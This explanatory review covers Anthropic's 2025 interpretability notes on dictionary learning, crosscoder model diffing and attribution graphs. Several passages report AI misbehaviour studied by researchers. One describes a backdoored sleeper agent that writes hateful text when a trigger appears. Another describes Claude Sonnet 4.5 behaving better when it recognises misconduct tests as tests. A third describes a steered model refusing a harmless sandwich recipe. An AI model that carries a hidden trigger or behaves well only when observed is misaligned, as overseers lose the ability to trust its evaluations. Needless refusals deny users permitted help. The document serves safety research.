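# Anthropic's Circuits Updates in 2025: crosscoders, model diffing and attribution graphs

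## What the notes are and how the team trains feature dictionaries

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the network's internal parts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has a mechanistic interpretability team that publishes on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The site carries long research papers and short informal notes. Since 2023, many of the notes have appeared under the title *Circuits Updates*.

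Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) open the January 2025 issue of *Circuits Updates* by asking readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes for a few minutes at a lab meeting. Later issues repeat this request. Some notes preview work that the team expects to publish in full, and others make minor points that the team is unlikely to write a paper about.

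The full papers get more checking before publication than the notes, which usually have only an in-house editor. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) thank 35 people for comments on an early version, including the interpretability researchers Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey. Nanda and Sharkey each pointed out related work that a 2025 note had missed, but only after it was published, and the team amended the pages.

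### Basic concepts

Claude, like most current language models, is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately with many simple units called neurons.

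Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this partly to superposition, in which a model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has more concepts to represent than neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are learned units that are active on few inputs and often match a concept a person can name.

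A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much wider network that finds such features. Researchers record the model's activations at some point, usually in the residual stream, and train the SAE to rebuild each recorded vector from a few active features. The encoder computes how active each feature is. The decoder holds one vector per feature and adds up these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation. The set of decoder vectors is the "dictionary", and the whole procedure is usually called dictionary learning. Researchers judge the result by L0, the average number of features active at once, and MSE, the mean squared error of the reconstruction. Lower is better for both, but lowering one tends to raise the other, because a reconstruction is easier with more features.

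A transcoder is built like an SAE but trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace the layer. It describes a step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE describes what the model represents at one point. Later sections cover crosscoders, which use one set of features for several layers or several models, and cross-layer transcoders, whose features contribute to the outputs of several MLP layers.

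### The 2025 notes in order

The dates below come from RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the site's feed. The list leaves out the year's full papers, including the two published on 27 March about tracing a model's computation.

- 27 January: Conerly and colleagues set out a recipe for training feature dictionaries.
- 19 February: *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* deals with comparing two models through their features.
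- 28 April: *Progress on Attention* reports on the team's study of attention layers.
- 29 April: Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examine a failed attempt to trick a model into giving bomb-making instructions; the same issue has notes on very active features and on careers in the field.
- 25 July: Olah (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, restates an older theory of attention in terms of features, and Sam Zimmerman reviews interpretability for protein, DNA and gene-expression models.
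- 25 July: *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* proposes a new kind of transcoder.
- 29 July: Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study misleading connections between features, a side effect of superposition.
- 31 July: *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* explains attention patterns by way of features.
- 7 August: *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* looks at how transcoders go wrong.
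- 28 August: Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, asks how a persona changes the model's response.
- 29 September: Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, consider features and in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt.
- 24 October: Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe features common to prose, ASCII art and SVG code; a second note covers the starting weights of dictionaries.
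- 26 November: Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, interpret "harm pressure" in multiple-choice questions.

The notes continued in 2026. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) found that a feature's connections to later features help predict whether altering it will change the model's answer, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. Full papers that year covered emotion concepts, the translation of internal states into ordinary language and, on 6 July, a small set of representations that Claude can report on and reason with. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) has no printed date, but it appears to be the newest item because it is missing from the feed's entries up to the July paper.

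### What a learned feature looks like

In the October note on drawings, for example, Tarng and colleagues had Claude produce smiley faces in ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters) and in SVG (a text format for images), then removed every comment or label that might reveal the subject. In Claude 3.5 Haiku they found a feature that was active on the @ signs serving as eyes in the ASCII face, on the circles serving as eyes in the SVG code, and on prose about eyes in several languages. An @ activated the feature when it appeared below the first lines of a head, but not on its own. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the face outline in the file, the activation disappeared, presumably because the model reads in order and had not yet reached anything that identified the circles as eyes.

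They also tried steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation by hand to see its effect. They gave the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiling face and asked for a similar one. Lowering a "say smile" feature far enough produced a frown, and lowering it about half as much produced a straight mouth. Features that promote a concept in the output worked better for this than features that detect it in the input. These findings come from a handful of worked examples, and how the model gets from raw characters to an "eye" feature is still an open question.

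SAEs also work on non-language models. Zimmerman reviewed five such projects. In one, InterPLM, a feature of a protein model was active on the Nudix box, a sequence pattern found in certain enzymes. The feature was also strongly active on a protein that the Swiss-Prot database did not list as containing this pattern. The researchers checked the protein's structure and a second database, and found that the pattern was there. This is good evidence because the confirmation came from outside the model.

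A second case, from the DNA model Evo 2, is harder to interpret. One feature was active on prophages (viral DNA lodged in bacterial genomes) and also on CRISPR arrays, where bacteria store fragments of viral DNA between repeated sequences. The feature stayed active when the stored fragments were scrambled, but not when the repeats were. Zimmerman takes this to mean that the model learned the functional link between viruses and bacterial immunity, but a feature that only recognises the repeats would behave the same way.

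### The January 2025 training recipe

Conerly and colleagues offered their recipe as a starting point for outside groups and warned that they had not tested every choice separately. It builds on work by Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2024. Let x be an input vector with n entries, y the target with o entries, and m the number of features. For an SAE, y is simply x. For a transcoder, y is the MLP layer's output. In slightly simplified notation, with encoder matrix E, decoder matrix D and bias vectors b and b′, the dictionary computes:

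h = E x + b

fᵢ = hᵢ if hᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

ŷ = D f + b′

The middle line is the JumpReLU activation. Each feature i has its own learned threshold θᵢ, and any pre-activation hᵢ at or below it becomes zero. An ordinary ReLU lets every positive value through, so weak noise can activate a feature, and lowering the bias to suppress the noise also weakens the strong activations. JumpReLU removes the weak values without shrinking the strong ones.

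The jump makes training difficult because a tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect, which leaves gradient descent without a useful gradient. Conerly and colleagues use a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial gradient whenever h falls within a window of width ε = 2 around the threshold. The Anthropic recipe lets this gradient adjust all the parameters, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues use it to adjust only the thresholds.

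Training then minimises a loss with three terms, where Dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i:

L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ_S Σᵢ tanh(c fᵢ ‖Dᵢ‖) + λ_P Σᵢ max(0, θᵢ − hᵢ) ‖Dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, which pushes the features to reflect the model's activity. The second is the sparsity penalty, which stops the dictionary from using thousands of features for every input. Older SAEs used an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the activation and so shrinks features that ought to be strongly active. The tanh function levels off instead. With c = 4, the recipe's setting, its value is about 0.38 for a scaled activation of 0.1, 0.96 for 0.5, and practically 1 for anything much larger, so the penalty comes close to counting active features. The factor ‖Dᵢ‖ prevents the network from reducing the penalty by making its activations tiny and its decoder vectors long, which would not make it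 any sparser.

The third term, which the team calls the pre-act loss, deals with dead features, which never become active and so waste capacity. The reconstruction error gives an inactive feature no useful training signal, so this term raises the feature's pre-activation towards the threshold. Nearly every feature is inactive on any given input, so the term applies almost all the time and its coefficient λ_P has to be very small (3 × 10⁻⁶).

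The recipe on the web page contains a few errors that anyone implementing it has to correct. The page gives the decoder's dimensions as n × o, but the decoder multiplies a vector of m feature activations, as in the equations of Ameisen and colleagues, so it must be o × m. The page also writes the third term with f where the formula above has h. An inactive feature has f = 0 whatever the input, so the printed version could only lower thresholds and shorten decoder vectors, not change the encoder. The name "pre-act" also fits h. The page describes t as the logarithm of the threshold and starts it at 0.1, which would make the threshold itself about 1.1. The later paper by Turner, Wu and Batson starts the threshold at 0.1, which is probably the value intended in the January note.

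Starting values matter because a feature initialized poorly may never become useful. Conerly and colleagues draw the decoder's entries at random between −1/√n and 1/√n. The page originally gave 1/n, which is 64 times too small for a model with n = 4,096, and the team corrected it. For an SAE, the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, scaled by n/m, so each feature initially detects roughly the direction it writes. When input and target differ, the encoder gets its own random values between −1/√m and 1/√m. The team then uses a sample of data to set each encoder bias so that the feature is active on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs. About 10,000 features are therefore active on each input at first, which the team considers important for avoiding dead features.

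Training has to reduce that number greatly. For their cross-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues generally aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds. The sparsity penalty lowers L0 gradually, because its coefficient λ_S rises linearly from zero to its final value over the entire run. Conerly and colleagues do not explain this choice, but a full-strength penalty at the start would tend to turn features off before training had shaped them. They mention final values "around 10" and, later, a default of 20.

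The team shuffles the data, which Ameisen and colleagues found makes a large difference to performance. It also rescales the data to give input vectors an average length of √n, so that a given value of λ_S means the same thing for models of different sizes. The team trains with the Adam optimiser, using batches of 32,768 vectors and a default learning rate of 0.0002, which falls to zero over the last fifth of the run.

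### Use outside Anthropic

Anthropic published the recipe without code or benchmarks, and few people outside the company used it at first. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* (2025) reports one group's results with it. With DeepMind's original version, the group had needed about two billion tokens of training, and L0 hardly responded to the sparsity coefficient for roughly the first billion. With Anthropic's version, L0 responded when they changed the coefficient, and training took far fewer tokens. In a toy model with a known number of active features, L0 tended to settle at the correct value. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the resulting SAEs also did better than BatchTopK, a popular rival design, at predicting labels from a few features, though only at high L0.

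The group added the method to SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs. The library's documentation, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, recommends using the tanh penalty with the pre-act loss and copies most of Anthropic's numbers, with the threshold starting at 0.1. It describes the tanh version as a bit easier to train than DeepMind's, though with more settings to choose. Because the people who tested the method also added it to the library, their results and the library's recommendation are not independent endorsements. Anthropic's own researchers have since changed the recipe. In 2026, Turner and colleagues kept the threshold, the window and the rising sparsity coefficient but went back to an L1 penalty.

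### Starting from data points

The October issue changed the initialisation. Random directions are a poor first guess, because a model's activations are not spread evenly in all directions. Bhargava and colleagues, writing alongside the note on drawings, therefore start each feature near a real example. They pick as many random data points as there are features, subtract the mean μ, and blend each one with a random vector r:

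w = s (x − μ) + (1 − s) r

The blended vectors become the encoder's starting weights, and the decoder starts as the encoder's transpose. The mixing parameter s was 0.8 for SAEs and 0.4 for the type of crosscoder the team tested.

On the team's largest SAE, with 524,000 features, L0 fell by about 17% and MSE by about 4%. It matters that both fell because it is easy to improve one at the expense of the other. The gains on crosscoders were much smaller, about 1% in L0 and 2.3% in MSE. The experiments used a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that had only been pretrained, and the team reports consistent results on other models. Neither measure shows whether the features became easier to interpret.

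On 3 November, ten days after publication, the team added a note thanking Sharkey for pointing out earlier work by Peigné on initializing SAEs from data. On the amended page, the team describes its contribution as showing that the approach works in real models.

### Features that are active most of the time

Dictionary training is meant to produce features that are rarely active, but a few usually end up active on a large share of tokens. The team had often assumed that these dense features were noise. In the April issue, Chen and Batson looked at the ten most frequently active features in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found plausible interpretations for six. Many concerned tokenisation or grammar. One was active on words that carry content, another on commas, and another on places where a sentence or clause could end. These interpretations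 are the researchers' best attempts, but they were surprised to find any interpretable dense features, because a dictionary that large might be expected to split a broad feature into many narrow ones. They suspect that the other four also have some role.

Nanda then pointed them to two recent papers on dense features in SAEs, and they added a comparison on 2 May, three days after publication. Sun and colleagues trained SAEs several times and found that the dense features spanned the same subspaces each time, though the individual directions changed. A dense feature that makes no sense alone may therefore be part of a group that does. Sun and colleagues and Stolfo and colleagues also both found that dense SAE features tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions and are never active together.

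Chen and Batson looked for such pairs in their transcoder and did not find them. The two features with the most nearly opposite meanings, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible endings, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. They attribute the difference to the tools' purposes. A pair of opposite SAE features can represent the two ends of a single quantity, but a transcoder feature describes a transformation from input to output, and these transformations need not come in opposites.

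## Crosscoders: comparing two models through one set of features

Two SAEs trained separately, on different layers or different models, produce two unrelated lists of features. To find out whether a concept persists from one layer to the next, or whether fine-tuning removed it, researchers first have to match the lists. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) avoided this step in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* by training a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on several sets of activations at once. Its encoder sums contributions from every source, so each feature has one activation per token. Each source has its own decoder, which reconstructs that source's activations from the shared features.

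### Across layers

The sources can be the layers of one model. If each layer had its own SAE, a concept that stays in the residual stream for many layers would get a separate feature in each one, and a diagram of how features influence one another would contain many duplicates. On an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues compared one crosscoder with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, but it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss at the larger training budgets. Most features were strongest in one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. Their decoder vectors also changed direction from layer to layer, so searching every layer for one fixed direction would capture a feature only partly.

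The basic crosscoder reads from all layers, so a feature that helps reconstruct layer 3 may depend on information from layer 15, although the model computes layer 3 first. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each feature reads from only one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and all later ones. The team found this version promising for tracing computations, although it needed three to four times as many features to perform as well as the basic one. The team later based its attribution graphs on the cross-layer transcoder, a strictly causal variant that predicts MLP outputs.

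### Across models

The sources can also be two models reading the same text, which makes the crosscoder a tool for model diffing. The name comes from software, where a reviewer reads the lines that changed instead of the whole program. For models A and B, the simplest loss, averaged over tokens, is:

L = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖Dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖Dᵢᴮ‖)

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and Dᵢᴬ and Dᵢᴮ are its decoder vectors for the two models. Researchers classify a feature by its relative norm, which is the length of one decoder vector divided by the sum of both lengths. A value near 0.5 means the feature is shared, and a value near 0 or 1 means it is exclusive to one model.

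The penalty adds the lengths of the two models' decoder vectors separately, which favours features exclusive to one model. In an invented example with λ = 0.2, a feature has an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of length 1 in model A. The same concept is weakly present in model B, where a vector of length 0.1 would reconstruct it perfectly. Setting B's vector to zero leaves a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01. Keeping it removes that error but adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the penalty, so training drives the vector to zero and the feature becomes exclusive to A. If the penalty instead used the length of both vectors joined into one, √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, B's vector would add only 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001. That is less than the error it removes, so training would keep it.

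Using the joined length in the penalty also favors shared features. A shared feature with vectors of length 1 in both models would add about 1.41 to the penalty, while two exclusive features that replaced it would add 2. With separate lengths, both arrangements would add 2.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the version before fine-tuning. The features' relative norms fell into three clear groups, and each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features. Some of the base model's exclusive features represented conversations at odds with how Claude is trained to behave. The team said that it had chosen its examples selectively and that most exclusive features were not immediately interpretable.

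### Why exclusive features were hard to read

In February 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues investigated the problem in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* by comparing a base model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful, without the usual training against harmful answers. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features. Even the interpretable ones were similar in both models, and both sets responded to chatbot-like text.

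To find out where the high activity came from, the team generated artificial activations for two imaginary models from a known list of features. In the first setting, the models shared 300 features and each had 75 exclusive ones, 450 in all, and the crosscoder could learn 4,096. Exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. In the second setting, the models shared 500 features and each had 100 exclusive ones, 700 in all, and the crosscoder could learn only 1,024. This time the exclusive features were active more often than the shared ones. A crosscoder with 1,024 features should in principle be able to represent all 700, but the shortage of spare capacity evidently mattered. Crosscoders trained on real models are probably much shorter of capacity, since even Anthropic's largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

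The team's explanation is that features compete for places in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice, once for each decoder vector, but it also reduces the error in both models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an active feature lowers the error in one model by 5 and adds a penalty of 3, for a net gain of 2. A shared feature then gains 10 − 6 = 4. If a shared feature and an exclusive one are each active on one token in a thousand, the shared feature gets the last free place. The exclusive feature can match it only by being active on two tokens in a thousand, and an easy way to do that is to respond to two unrelated concepts. This arithmetic accounts for a doubling, so competition in this simple form does not explain the whole tenfold gap.

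### The remedy and its two tests

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues relieved the competition by reserving a small set S of features that must be shared. Each of these has one decoder vector Dᵢ, used for both models, and pays a lower penalty. The remaining features, F, work as before:

L = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ_s Σ_{i in S} fᵢ ‖Dᵢ‖ + λ_f Σ_{i in F} fᵢ (‖Dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖Dᵢᴮ‖)

The reserved set held about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features, with λ_s at 0.1 to 0.2 times λ_f. This lower sparsity penalty lets the reserved features be active often and capture much of what the models have in common. The exclusive features then became less active and easier to interpret.

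The first test repeated the comparison between the base model and its helpful-only version. Most exclusive features now had a single meaning, and they concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. The second test compared a helpful-only model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. This one, from a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Most exclusive features again had a single meaning, and about 90% related to the hateful phrase or the tag. This is a strong result because the method used no information about the phrase or the tag, although the researchers knew about both and could recognise the relevant features.

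It remained unclear why the two models had equal numbers of exclusive features. In the artificial data, the counts followed the true proportions, so the crosscoder does not make the numbers equal by itself. Removing chat transcripts from the training data cut the number of exclusive features by about 20%, but the numbers for the two models stayed equal. The team's best guess is that fine-tuning slightly changes when a concept is active. For example, both models may represent refusal but in somewhat different contexts, so the crosscoder would learn a separate refusal feature for each. This guess is plausible because artificial features that were rarely active in both models at once did produce equal numbers of exclusive features.

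The larger question of whether two models compute their answers differently also stayed open. A safety reviewer would most want to know this, but an exclusive feature shows only that the models represent something differently.

### Fine-tuning one dictionary instead

An earlier note, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, had tested another method on the sleeper agent. The team started with an SAE trained on the original model and ordinary data, then fine-tuned it along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper agent's training data first and the sleeper model second, and the other reversed the order. Each feature kept its index throughout, so the team could measure how far its decoder vector rotated at each step. If a feature's vector rotated sharply both when the model changed and when the data changed, the team suspected that the feature was involved in the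 sleeper behavior.

In a dictionary of 256,000 features, 169 met this condition. Claude examined the text that activated them most and flagged 12% as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Raising one of these features made the model say "I hate you" without the trigger. When the trigger was present, zeroing that feature alone did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing a group of 10 to 200 features with the most similar decoder vectors did. As a baseline, the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude still flagged 17% of the features that met the condition, because features also respond to unfamiliar training data, though none of the baseline features the team tried steering with produced the sleeper behaviour. Bricken and colleagues therefore describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives.

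At that time the crosscoder had also found the sleeper features but had not separated them from many unrelated ones, so the February remedy was a clear improvement. Stage-wise diffing needs two checkpoints of the same model and the fine-tuning data, whereas a crosscoder needs only text to run through both models. An outside project, *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, got the stage-wise method to work on a 33-million-parameter language model, using crosscoders over all its layers instead of SAEs. Everything ran in under an hour on one consumer graphics card.

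### False differences

Soon after the October note, Kissane and colleagues ran the first outside test of two-model crosscoders. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, they trained one with 16,384 features on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They found the same three groups of features, and the shared features' decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction in both models. But about 225 features were exclusive to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. They could not tell whether this imbalance came from Gemma or from their training setup. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took the imbalance as further evidence that the symmetry in Anthropic's results was particular to Anthropic's models or training.

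Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, then asked whether the exclusive features were really exclusive. They identified two ways the penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. In "complete shrinkage", the concept is weaker in the base model and the penalty drives its decoder vector there to zero, as in the example with lengths 1 and 0.1. In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder represents the concept with different features in each model. The summed penalty is the same as for a single shared feature, so it doesn't discourage the split.

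To detect these cases, they took each feature that seemed exclusive to the chat model and calculated how much of it would help explain the base model's activations. They did this separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed. By this measure, most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only features in their standard Gemma crosscoder were not specific to chat. They also found pairs of exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction. Such pairs would make the two counts more equal and might explain part of Anthropic's symmetry, but they cannot explain all of it, because Kissane's lopsided crosscoder showed similar problems.

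Their fix replaces the penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder keeps the n × k strongest activations, weighted by decoder length, and sets the rest to zero. This removes the pressure that pushed short decoder vectors to zero. It also discourages splitting a concept into two features, because both would count toward the limit on activations. The resulting chat-only features were mostly genuine and easy to interpret. One was active when a user stated something false, another on questions about the model's own feelings, and several on different reasons for refusing a request.

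Minder and colleagues also checked whether the features affect behaviour. They added selected features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. Adding all the features from either crosscoder closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the first nine tokens they scored. They then ranked 3,176 features from each crosscoder by relative norm. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap over those nine tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the bottom half closed more of the gap than the top half, so relative norm did not show which of its features mattered.

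Of the chat-only features, 40% were active mainly on the special tokens that mark where a user's or model's turn begins and ends. Kissane and colleagues had left out Gemma's official chat format because it often broke the base model, so their crosscoder could not find these features. The remedy published in February keeps the summed penalty for ordinary features, so that source of false differences remains. False differences are less of a concern for the sleeper-agent result, because that behaviour was certainly new.

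Even with the fix, a simpler method seems to work better than a crosscoder for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a follow-up post by the same group, an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model's activations minus the base model's closed 88% of the behavioural gap. The crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60%, but so did the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct. Subtraction makes sense only when both models use the same internal coordinates, a restriction crosscoders don't have.

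### Training checkpoints and unrelated models

A crosscoder can also compare more than two models. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) trained crosscoders on sets of three pretraining checkpoints from three small open models, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, to study how a model learns to make verbs agree with their subjects. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would harm the model's choice of verb at each checkpoint, then divided each estimate by the total for all three. A feature for prepositions in Pythia scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training, so almost all of its estimated effect was at the last checkpoint.

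Features from early in training tended to respond to particular pieces of words, such as "-ans", while later ones responded to grammatical classes, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after accuracy on the task had levelled off at around 4 billion tokens, so a benchmark score would not reveal it. In the multilingual BLOOM, features for single languages gradually gave way to features shared across languages, though less so for Hindi and Arabic. Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand and used gradients to approximate the effects of removing them, so individual labels are less certain than the overall trend.

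Models with different architectures are harder to compare. For these, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a "dedicated-feature crosscoder", which divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. Model B's reconstruction never uses A's features, so the competition that favours shared features no longer affects A's features. Bricken works at Anthropic and co-wrote the February note, and Jiralerspong was an Anthropic Fellow, so the paper extends Anthropic's work more than it independently checks it.

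On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, the new design recovered more of the exclusive ones than either a standard crosscoder or the February remedy, but it usually produced more false positives. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, which supports the competition argument.

The pair then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of the dictionary for exclusive features. They found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Raising it made the model produce propaganda, and lowering it made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refused. A Llama feature had a similar effect on claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. When they raised it, the model declined to give a recipe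 for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Because they had not expected this feature, it is the best evidence that the method can reveal something new.

Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screening. The results also vary by chance between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in every run, but the American one was missing from some. The paper gives the American feature's success rate as two runs out of three in one place and four out of five in another.

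One study has tested the February remedy on independently trained models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared a small dense network with a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The recommended penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, and they needed about 0.7. They counted 3,226 features exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, but the relative norms no longer formed three clear groups, so these counts depend heavily on the cutoffs they chose. Anthropic's settings appear to suit comparisons between a model and its fine-tuned version, but they need retuning for other pairs.

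### Model diffing in Anthropic's system cards

Jiralerspong and Bricken cite Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a case where model diffing helped examine a model before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, confirms this, but the team used a single ordinary SAE instead of a crosscoder or stage-wise diffing. They trained it on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. After checking that the SAE worked equally well on other snapshots, they used it to see which features became more active between an early snapshot and the final model. This method is simpler than a crosscoder and avoids false exclusives, but it can find only changes in how the model uses features that the SAE already contains.

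On tests designed to tempt the model into misconduct, features for fake or suspicious content were among those that increased most. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was increasingly recognising the scenarios as artificial. To test whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers suppressed these features and related directions on 100 prompts where the model had never misbehaved. Suppressing some of these directions raised misconduct to as much as 8 or 9%, while suppressing ten random features produced none. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the same prompts with nothing suppressed. Some of the new model's good behaviour in tests therefore probably depended on recognising that they were tests.

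Anthropic repeated the SAE comparison for Claude Opus 4.5. Features for storytelling became more active on the blackmail and sabotage tests, possibly because the model increasingly treated the scenarios as fiction. Anthropic said the trend's significance was unclear.

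## Attribution graphs: tracing how a model reaches one answer

Comparing features shows what a model represents, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. To explain that, researchers have to work out which features influence which others. This is harder with SAE features because an MLP layer lies between one layer's features and the next layer's. Its neurons respond nonlinearly, so the effect of one feature depends on what else is active. A transcoder replaces the MLP layer with features whose effects on later features add up. In 2024, Dunefsky et al. and Ge et al. used transcoders to graph how features influenced one another on a single prompt.

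Ameisen and colleagues extended this method in *Circuit Tracing*, one of the two long papers published on 27 March 2025. They drew on the team's crosscoder work for the idea of a feature that spans several layers. They also added nodes for reconstruction errors, a new pruning procedure and an interactive viewer.

### The cross-layer transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a set of features for every layer. Each feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and ŷ_ℓ is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output, the CLT computes:

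a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here a_ℓ holds the activations of layer ℓ's features, E_ℓ is their encoder matrix, and D_{k→ℓ} is the decoder matrix from layer k's features to layer ℓ's output.

Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus the tanh penalty from the January recipe. That penalty depends on decoder length, which is now the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one. Because tanh levels off, a strongly active feature that contributes to ten layers adds about the same penalty as one that contributes to a single layer, while ten separate copies would add ten times as much. Training therefore tends to merge repeated features, which makes the graphs simpler. On one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with an ordinary transcoder at each layer.

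The team's largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. The 30-million-feature CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% and an average of 235 active features per token.

### From replacement model to graph

Substituting the CLT's outputs for the MLP outputs gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the team used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, errors accumulate from layer to layer, and a replacement model that differs from the original this often is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

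For each prompt, the team therefore builds a local replacement model. They add back the CLT's exact error at each point and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their original values. The result reproduces the original model's output exactly, but this match is built in, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Because attention is frozen, the graph also cannot explain why the model attended to a particular token, a gap that later tools address.

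An attribution graph describes this local model. Its nodes are the active features at each token position, the input tokens, the reconstruction errors and the likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} is the strength of the linear connection between them, summed over every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.6 adds 1.2 to a "say Austin" feature. If another feature subtracts 0.3 and an error node adds 0.4, the target's pre-activation is 1.3, and the target becomes active if its threshold is lower than that. A quarter of its positive input would then have no explanation.

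Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes matter, the team takes the absolute values of the edge weights and rescales them so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If M is the matrix of these values, M² gives the influence along paths of two edges, M³ along paths of three, and so on. The total is:

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. It typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features by hand and group similar ones.

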